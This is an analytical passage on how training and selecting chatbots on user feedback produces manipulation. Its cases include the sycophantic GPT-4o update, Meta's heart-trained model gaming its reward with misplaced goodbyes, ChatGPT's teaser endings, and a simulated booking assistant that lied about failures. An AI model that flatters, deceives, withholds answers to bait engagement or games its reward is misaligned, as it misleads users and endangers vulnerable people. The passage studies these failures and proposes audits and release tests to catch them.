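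El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the simulated audience predicted real preferences fairly well in this task. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained descriptions misled anyone, and El and Zou did not repeat it for the election or social media messages.

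### What carries over from A/B testing

The selection model for A/B tests applies to much of this training. A rating, like a click, can reflect real benefit, successful deception and noise, so selecting the best-rated conversations favors all three. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the top sixteenth of conversations average about 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the expected result of picking the best of 25 variants. Neither procedure measures harm that appears after the measurement period ends.

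A trained model can go further beyond what anyone tested than the winner of an A/B test can. The winning page is one that earlier users have already seen, but the model writes a new reply in every conversation, and what it learned in one setting can affect its behaviour in another. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained only on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, although no user had ever rated it for doing so.

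Software can write the variants in an A/B test too, as in Meta's system for promotional emails, but staff could read all 50 messages before the test began, whereas nobody can read every reply a chatbot might give. Nobody wrote the advice about subtitles or decided that it should follow a failed booking.

Repair is harder for the same reason. An engineer who moves the "yes" button back knows that the confusing layout is gone, but one who retrains a chatbot can only check a sample of its replies. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 with them, and the average harm across the sample may look negligible even if all 20 contain dangerous advice.

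## What has happened in deployed chatbots

The training experiments by Williams and colleagues relied on simulated users, so they don't measure how strongly real people reward flattery or deception. Companies that have trained or selected chatbots using their customers' reactions provide better evidence. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

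### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained how it makes such updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on criteria such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

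OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

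Changes that pass separate tests can cause problems when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward signals score a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the frank reply 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, and that the company picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. The winner was a version that staff called "HH". Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were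 more likely to come back to it daily.

User approval therefore counted twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to choose HH. If training on user ratings had led the model to flatter people, a test of whether people liked the model could hardly reveal the problem.

OpenAI's other measurements did not reveal the sycophancy either. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. Some people who tried the model by hand told the company that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and chose to release the update.

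The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the new version. That night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version.

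People in the A/B test liked a model that the public then ridiculed, possibly because praise can look sincere in a single reply. Users may notice that it is indiscriminate only after seeing a lot of it or comparing replies with other people's. The loudest critics may also have differed from the average user.

OpenAI was cautious in attributing the flattery to the ratings, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that teams at the company traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account includes an experiment in which OpenAI repeated the training without the ratings. The company's diagnosis is still stronger evidence than an outsider's guess. For example, the software developer Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, at first blamed an instruction in the system prompt to match the user's "vibe", and later added that OpenAI had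 ruled this out.

### When the risk became known

Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But a researcher had described the general danger in 2021, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. He asked colleagues to look into the emails.

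The accounts differ on what OpenAI knew about HH itself. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if no one recorded that discussion in the formal test results.

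If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had already identified the specific problem, and releasing HH was closer to ignoring a known risk than to failing to check for one. Even by OpenAI's account, the company released the model despite its experts' unresolved doubts and without a test that could have settled them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI certainly knew the new version was sycophantic, and it acted within a day. However, the version it restored, called "GG" and dating from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman publicly described the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GG is therefore the clearest case of the company knowingly keeping the trait, although it seems to have tolerated the flattery rather than wanted it.

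Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, and some of the cases began earlier, so it cannot account for all of them. A collection of cases also can't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

Harm to a small group is easy to miss in an A/B test. After releasing a later model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If all 70 were harmed and stopped using ChatGPT, the share of returning users would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

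OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite volunteers to try some models early. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

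GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal put staff under pressure to increase the same kind of number on which HH had done well, though it does not prove that anyone made the model more flattering.

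OpenAI argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Still, a high return rate is poor evidence that users are doing well. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

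### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research deliberately optimised chatbots for engagement two years before the GPT-4o episode. Its app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that left the underlying chatbot unchanged and added a second model. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most engaging.

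The second model learned from what users had done in earlier conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without any selection. (They describe groups of at least 10,000 people for tests of this kind.)

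| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. This is hard to see from the paper's abstract, which says that an increase in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%, but in the 30-day experiment, the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Conversation length was therefore a weak proxy even for retention, which is itself only a proxy for whether people benefit.

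Choosing the replies that users were most likely to give four stars, the top rating, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. This may be partly because users gave four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, so the top rating did little to distinguish good replies from ordinary ones.

Stronger selection had a larger effect, as the model of A/B testing predicts. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%. But each extra candidate uses more computing power, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so the researchers stayed with four.

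Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who found the replies captivating would talk for longer and return more often. That is reasonable for an entertainment app, but a lonely person who can't stop talking to a chatbot would produce the same data. None of the four measures they proposed (conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention) distinguishes enjoyment from dependence. The company intended to increase engagement, but the figures don't show whether the chosen replies did so by manipulating anyone.

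### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions. People who use Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside existing ones for helpfulness and safety.

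They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active a week later were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. These are correlations, and people who like the product from the start may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

The researchers then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

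| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies (approximate) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues present the 28% increase in hearts as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. In their results, however, the aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both versions trained on hearts lost some of their safety score.

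The rise in "bye" is an example of the model gaming its reward, in a way known as causal Goodhart. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes at the wrong moment, even though saying goodbye does not make a conversation pleasant. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version kept wishing them a fantastic day and saying goodbye.

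These farewells probably contributed little to the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice the usual number of hearts, adding the word to another 2.1% of replies should raise the total by about 2%, so the other 26 percentage points or so must have come from elsewhere. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, full of exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

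Because the three versions were otherwise trained alike, the test is direct evidence that rewarding users' reactions changed the chatbot's behaviour. The result for the moderate version is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The 28% gain is much too large for these repeat prompts to matter.

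The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, which is more worrying than a cheerful tone or an early goodbye, since neither is manipulative in itself. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Pleasant falsehoods are much harder to find than uses of "bye", which anyone can count. Han and colleagues found the change in tone partly by reading replies, and they note that this method doesn't scale and misses subtler changes.

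Chai and Meta both wanted satisfied users, but the proxies they used for satisfaction encouraged opposite behavior. Chai rewarded replies that kept a conversation going. The versions that Meta trained on heart reactions tended to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

### Teaser endings in ChatGPT

In March 2026, people complained that ChatGPT was ending its replies with hooks. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a layered haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what it was. Other replies offered a life-changing trick or a method known to fashion photographers. Some users said the promised information never appeared or did not exist.

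On 16 March, OpenAI announced in its release notes that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". On 5 May it introduced a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which it said asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI has not disclosed what caused this behavior.

MediaCat UK suggests that OpenAI aimed to increase engagement to make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT a month before the complaints. The article also says the hooks may have spread without anyone choosing them, because people in tests asked more follow-up questions when they saw them. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment. Both explanations are conjecture. They fit the company's incentives, but there is no published evidence that OpenAI trained or selected the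 model in this way.

The timing doesn't establish the cause either. MediaCat UK connects the hooks with the release of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's correction was to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI had updated that model on 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion that the article describes. The release notes for that update mention fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and improvements based on user feedback, which could mean written complaints rather than ratings used in training. The hooks might have come from an attempt to avoid dead ends that went too far, but they could also have come from clickbait in the training text or from paid annotators who liked offers of further help. Willison's guess about the system prompt was wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about these explanations too.

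We can judge the endings without knowing their cause. "If you want, I can also make a shopping list" is an ordinary offer. A reply that withholds the useful part of an answer, or promises a secret that does not exist, misleads the user into sending another message. If that extra use benefits OpenAI, the reply is a dark pattern under the definition based on effect and benefit. The complaints show that some people felt baited, but not how common such replies were or how many users they misled.

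### Whether users reward harmful replies

A chatbot can learn harmful habits from user ratings only if users prefer the harmful replies and the developer gives those preferences enough weight in training. Several studies have examined what users prefer but did not train a model on the results.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat their actions as justified. The other half talked to a version with instructions to treat the same kind of behaviour as unjustified. Compared with the second group, people who had talked to the agreeable version

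- rated the quality of its replies 9% higher,
- gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again,
- felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The experiment compared a chatbot that always agreed with one that always found fault, and did not include a balanced adviser. People may prefer agreement to criticism but still like a tactful, honest answer best. The researchers also did not know who had been at fault in these conflicts. Another experiment avoided that problem by having 804 people read stories in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and its results were in the same direction. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

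Participants called the sycophantic version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many probably did not notice that it was bound to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people recognize the sycophancy, but they did not test this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an article in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments involving 2,405 participants in total. They also reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This kind of sycophancy is therefore common in products that people use, although a survey of models' behaviour doesn't show how the models acquired it.

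*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real ratings. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used automatic classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that might "disempower" people by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude answered increasingly elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

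Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs was rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million sampled conversations. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. People who had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave more than average. Someone who believes in a conspiracy has no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it. A developer can therefore use ratings to find harm that users recognise in time, but may also reinforce harm they don't recognise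 by relying on those ratings.

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A person might give a thumbs-up because Claude helped with a difficult message, rather than because it took over the decision. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. But the pattern appeared in every subject area, so higher ratings for conversations about relationships can't fully explain it.

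A separate Anthropic study from 2026 measured sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. In the passage that Willison quotes, a classifier found it in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures don't show whether users rewarded the sycophancy or whether training on their ratings caused it.

Cheng and colleagues think that optimising models for immediate satisfaction has probably already made them more inclined to appease users. They infer this from what people prefer, since none of the experiments in their 2025 paper involved training a model on ratings. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing the link by examining a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and can supply the reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and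 harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training a chatbot with such a model would do little to discourage these replies, but the test does not show that any of Claude's behaviour arose in this way.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these models, because it unfolded over several months and has other possible explanations. For example, people may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become rarer as models made fewer of them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

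## Detecting and preventing manipulation that no one chose

OpenAI has not explained where ChatGPT's teaser endings came from, but it could still start reducing them. Similarly, a company or regulator can find a manipulative design without knowing how it arose or what anyone intended. The most direct method is to show one group of people the suspect design and another group a neutral one, and compare what they choose.

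### Comparison with a neutral design

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, used this method on a representative sample of American adults. The 2019 draft by Luguri and Strahilevitz describes the set-up. The 1,963 participants thought they were answering a survey about privacy. Near the end, the researchers pretended to calculate a "privacy propensity score" and told everyone that they were unusually concerned about privacy. They would therefore automatically receive an identity theft protection plan, free for six months and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan didn't exist, but participants believed they would have to pay if they did not decline it. They saw one of three designs:

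- The neutral design offered "Accept" and "Decline" on the first screen.
- The mild design offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". People who chose the second had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason.
- The aggressive design added a page about identity theft, on which people had to stay for at least ten seconds before they could go on declining.

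People who saw the mild design were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as those who saw the neutral one, and people who saw the aggressive design were almost four times as likely. Unlike the mild design, the aggressive one provoked a strong backlash. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones.

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people. But their experiment compared acceptance rates between designs, and it would have given the same result if the mild design had come from an A/B test that nobody understood. In the 2019 draft, they proposed a legal rule based on such comparisons, under which a design that more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral one would automatically be unlawful.

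They call this a "more likely than not" approach, and some algebra shows why doubling is the threshold. Let n be the acceptance rate under the neutral design and d the rate under the suspect one. If everyone who accepts the neutral design would also accept the other, the share of acceptances that the suspect design caused is

$$\frac{d-n}{d}$$

which is more than half whenever d is greater than 2n. Any particular customer who accepted is then more likely than not to have done so because of the design.

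The consent screen with the swapped buttons would pass easily. It raised opt-ins from 20% to 23%, so by this formula the swap caused only 13% of the opt-ins. That understates the share of mistaken opt-ins, which was 17%, because the swap also lost some people who wanted the emails. If more than half of users accept the neutral design, no design can fail. Luguri and Strahilevitz acknowledge that the rule misses some unlawful designs, and would add a second inquiry that balances several considerations. Honest persuasion could also fail the rule, since a clearer description of a good offer might double acceptance too.

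A newer experiment avoids part of this problem by giving some participants a known goal. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how Strahilevitz and three colleagues built a realistic imitation of a video streaming site and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up. Everyone faced six privacy choices, and some saw dark patterns such as repeated prompts or extra clicks. The researchers told half the participants to choose the most private settings. Dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, even in the group told to protect it.

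In that group, participants who made a less private choice had failed to reach their assigned goal, so nobody had to guess what they wanted. A company could test its consent screen the same way, by asking recruits to refuse the emails and counting how many end up subscribed. The count would tend to be too low, because people with explicit instructions probably pay more attention than ordinary customers.

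The newer study found effects across education levels. This qualifies the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it, because a design can affect every group and still affect some more than others.

### Who decides what is neutral

Even Luguri and Strahilevitz's neutral design gave the plan an advantage, because participants learned that they were already enrolled and that the first six months were free. The researchers therefore regard acceptance in that group as an upper limit on real demand. With a lower baseline, the other two designs would have looked more manipulative.

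In a lawsuit, each side would prefer a different baseline. Suppose that 25% of users accept when shown a suspect design, 15% when shown the company's idea of a neutral screen, and 10% when shown the regulator's. The suspect design's acceptance rate is about 1.7 times the company's baseline and 2.5 times the regulator's, so it breaks the doubling rule only if the regulator's baseline is used.

The company's existing page is a particularly bad baseline, because earlier rounds of testing may already have made it confusing. A better baseline would give both options the same size and colour, require one click for either, and put "yes" on the left for half the participants and on the right for the rest. Several people with no stake in the result could also write their own neutral screens. If the suspect design more than doubles acceptance compared with each of these neutral screens, the choice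 of baseline matters much less.

This is harder for systems with no obvious neutral setting. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a chatbot can't answer a question about a marital quarrel without adopting some tone. In such cases it may be easier to ask people whether they got what they wanted.

### Counting the choices people meant to make

Until now the consent-screen example has assumed that everyone understood version A. Suppose instead that the company surveys people in both groups right after they choose, and finds that a few misread A as well:

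| Among 10,000 users of each version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ins | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Intended opt-ins | 1,900 | 1,850 |
| Unintended opt-ins | 100 | 450 |

B gets 300 more opt-ins than A but 50 fewer intended opt-ins. The shortfall of 50 is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference in unintended opt-ins is about 15 standard errors. The evidence against B is therefore that it signs up people who did not want the emails, and this would hold even if B attracted as many willing subscribers as A.

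A company can build this into its release rule:

$$\text{choose the variant } v \text{ that maximises } M(v), \text{ subject to } U(v) \le L$$

A company can compare designs on its usual metric, such as opt-ins, while limiting the share of all users who make a choice they did not intend. If that share is 1% for design A and 4.5% for design B, and the company tolerates at most 2%, it keeps A even though B has more opt-ins.

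It could instead subtract a penalty for each unintended opt-in. If the penalty equals the value of one opt-in, only intended opt-ins count and A wins. B wins if the penalty is below about 0.86 of that value. Unlike a limit, a penalty lets a sufficiently profitable variant mislead any number of people.

The limit can't be zero, because some people will misread even the clearest screen. It could be set slightly above the error rate of the best design the company has found, and lower for an annual subscription than for a newsletter. It should also be a fixed rate rather than a margin over the previous version, because if each version may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten releases can add five points.

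Survey answers are imperfect evidence of what people meant. Some people won't admit a mistake, and others will say they never wanted the emails because the first one annoyed them. If 30% of those who pressed the wrong button claim they meant to, the survey will show 70 unintended opt-ins for A and 315 for B. A still does better, but B would now pass a limit of 3.5%. People who ignore the survey may also differ from those who answer.

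Dickinson recommends interviews or eye tracking to check whether a winning design reflects demand or confusion. He also suggests confirmation screens and an easy way to undo a choice. Both help users directly, and the company can measure confusion by counting how many people change their answer, without relying on what users remember.

Testing many variants weakens the limit. Suppose a company tries 20 variants that each mislead 2.5% of users, and surveys about 200 of the people who opt in under each. The typical error in U is then half a point, so each variant has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the 2% limit, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A fresh survey of the chosen variant would have an 84% chance of showing that it exceeds the limit.

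### Guardrails and long-run holdouts

A limit on unintended choices is one kind of guardrail metric. Refunds, complaints and account deletions are easier to count, but a short test often measures them too imprecisely to be useful. If a team blocks a release only when a guardrail gets worse by a statistically significant amount, it will approve many harmful variants because the test was too small to detect the harm.

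The team can reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. In the consent-screen test, the standard error for users who deleted the app was 0.42 percentage points. With a margin of one point and the usual 95% confidence, the team could release B only if the measured loss was below about 0.3 points.

Some harm takes months to appear. A company can look for it with a long-run holdout, which keeps a small random group of users on an old version while everyone else receives the new ones. If 1% of users still have January's app in December, comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect of the year's changes, including any that were too small to notice individually. With a million users, the holdout would contain 10,000 people. If about 90% of users normally stay for the year, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a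 change in retention of about 0.8 percentage points.

Google used long experiments to study advertising on its search pages. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that the effect a company sees during an A/B test doesn't always predict the effect after launch, when users have had time to change their behaviour. They concentrated on ads blindness and sightedness, which their blog post *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes as changes in how likely people are to interact with ads.

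A second blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), summarises what Google found. Showing more ads raised revenue at first but lowered the ads' average quality. People gradually looked at and clicked on ads less, and fewer came back. Showing fewer ads earned less in the short term but more in the long term. As a result, Google halved the advertising on its mobile search pages.

A short test can show a gain from a change that reduces revenue in the long run. Suppose extra ads immediately raise revenue by 5%, but over several months users become 8% less likely to click on any ad. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of 3.4%, although a two-week test would have shown a gain.

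The company can end the experiment by showing both groups the same pages, which separates what users have learned from the effect of what they are currently seeing. If people who previously saw more ads still click less, the earlier pages must have changed their habits.

### Why retention is not enough

The Google result is encouraging because the company's long-term interest turned out to match its users' comfort. But people search often and can learn to skip ads without losing anything. Someone who joins a single paid plan by mistake doesn't get repeated chances to learn. Ads can also annoy people without deceiving them, so these experiments don't show that long-term revenue would have exposed a dark pattern.

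Luguri and Strahilevitz's results suggest that mild dark patterns cause little backlash, so a company that monitors complaints and departures may catch only the aggressive ones. However, their evidence covers only immediate reactions. The researchers told participants the truth at the end of the survey, and nobody received a bill, the point at which many real customers would have become angry.

A high retention rate may also result from habit, dependence or obstacles to leaving. A long-run holdout doesn't rule out these causes, because a harder cancellation process or a recommender that has changed people's tastes can keep more customers for the whole year.

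A company could measure how much retention depends on obstacles by offering one-click cancellation to a random group of subscribers. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 subscribers stay for another month under the normal process, and 9,000 of 10,000 stay when leaving is easy. Then up to 500 in every 10,000 are staying because it is hard to leave. Some of the extra cancellations may be impulsive, so the company should check how many of those people soon rejoin.

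Dependence is harder to measure because a dependent user may not want to leave. A company could ask people after a week away from the app whether they were glad of the break. But volunteers would probably be less dependent than the average user, and people who badly missed the app might have missed it because it was good for them. Retention is still worth tracking because a fall is a warning sign.

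### Auditing the experiment records

Dickinson also recommends regular internal audits of a company's interfaces, with lawyers and advocates for users among the reviewers. An audit that looks only at finished screens will miss much of what the test records contain. Four kinds of record are particularly useful:

- **Hypotheses written before the test.** If a designer moved two buttons for consistency and expected no effect, a 15% rise in opt-ins needs an explanation.
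- **Rejected variants.** They show whether the company tried a clearer screen and dropped it because it scored lower.
- **Explanations of wins.** A reviewer can check whether someone tested the explanation or only found it plausible.
- **Reversals.** When a company withdraws a winning design, as Amazon eventually did with its pop-up ads, the reason may reveal a harm that its usual metrics miss.

Reviewers can't investigate thousands of tests equally closely, so they should start with unexpectedly large wins on screens where most users would rather say no. Users' random mistakes raise the metric on those screens.

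An audit can also measure whether a whole testing programme tends to select designs that confuse users. A company could survey users of every variant in a random sample of its tests, including variants it did not release. If 1.5% of choices are unintended in the average variant tested and 2.1% in the average variant released, selection is adding 0.6 percentage points per release. This difference estimates the covariance term of the Price equation. Each survey can be small because only the averages matter, and the audit doesn't require anyone to determine what a designer intended.

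Such an audit depends on honest records. A team that expects a review may invent its hypothesis after seeing the result, so the testing software should record a dated hypothesis before the test can start. The company also has to save the variants that lost, which its staff would otherwise have little reason to keep.

### What outsiders can check

Outside auditors usually lack those records unless a company shares them or a court or regulator obtains them. They can still crawl public pages, recruit people to use a copy of an interface, collect users' feeds through a browser extension, or ask customers what they thought they were buying.

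In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) notes that the prevalence of dark patterns implies that they are effective but does not prove it. A crawler can show how common they are, but showing that they work requires an experiment. The article *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* describes workshops and a shared online channel where researchers from different fields exchange such work with enforcement staff.

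An outsider can experiment on a copied screen with few participants when the effect is large. About 200 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 10% to 20%. Detecting the consent screen's rise from 20% to 23% takes about 2,900 per group, and the experiment would also have to reproduce the habits that made people press the wrong button.

Strahilevitz and his colleagues are studying whether California's privacy regulations have reduced dark patterns there. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they have found that the rules work, but companies exploit gaps in them and develop new kinds of dark patterns that a count of known types would miss.

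### Release tests for chatbots

The same release rule can apply to a chatbot. M might be the share of users who return, and U the share of conversations in which the chatbot flatters, deceives or otherwise manipulates someone. The company doesn't release a model that exceeds the limit on U, however well it did in the A/B test. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases on such grounds.

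The limit should apply to each group of users separately. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in half of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and in none of its conversations with other users, the average rate is 1%, which would pass a limit of 2%. Testers don't know in advance which groups matter, so they could send the same question with many different user profiles and look for answers that change when they shouldn't. Preferably, the profiles would be based on what the product stores about its users.

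Rare behaviour also takes many conversations to find. Testers need about 3n conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in n. That is 300 conversations for a problem that occurs once in a hundred, and 30,000 for one that occurs once in ten thousand. A person or program must then recognise the problem. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned milder forms of manipulation that the automatic judge let through.

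Testing for one behaviour does little to detect another. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy, and in 2026 users complained about teaser endings. A model can pass a test for agreeing too readily and still withhold the useful part of an answer. Companies will need new tests as they discover new problems, and should keep reading ordinary conversations to find those that no test covers yet.

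Developers can also limit how much influence user feedback has in training. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, helpfulness fell by about 0.4 points for each additional percentage point of hearts as the weight given to hearts rose to 0.1, the smaller weight, and by nearly 0.7 points beyond it. The estimate for the smaller weight is imprecise, but a low cap seems to avoid much of the damage. A cap doesn't remove the incentive to please people, and even a small weight may matter if the other rewards are nearly the same for an honest reply and a pleasant one.

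Developers can also use ratings to find failures without training directly on the ratings. Low ratings can help staff find harm that users recognise, such as when a user regrets sending a message that Claude wrote. But a developer who automatically trained against every low rating would teach a booking assistant to hide failed bookings, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Staff would first have to read the conversation to see whether the customer was complaining about the chatbot or about the failed booking.
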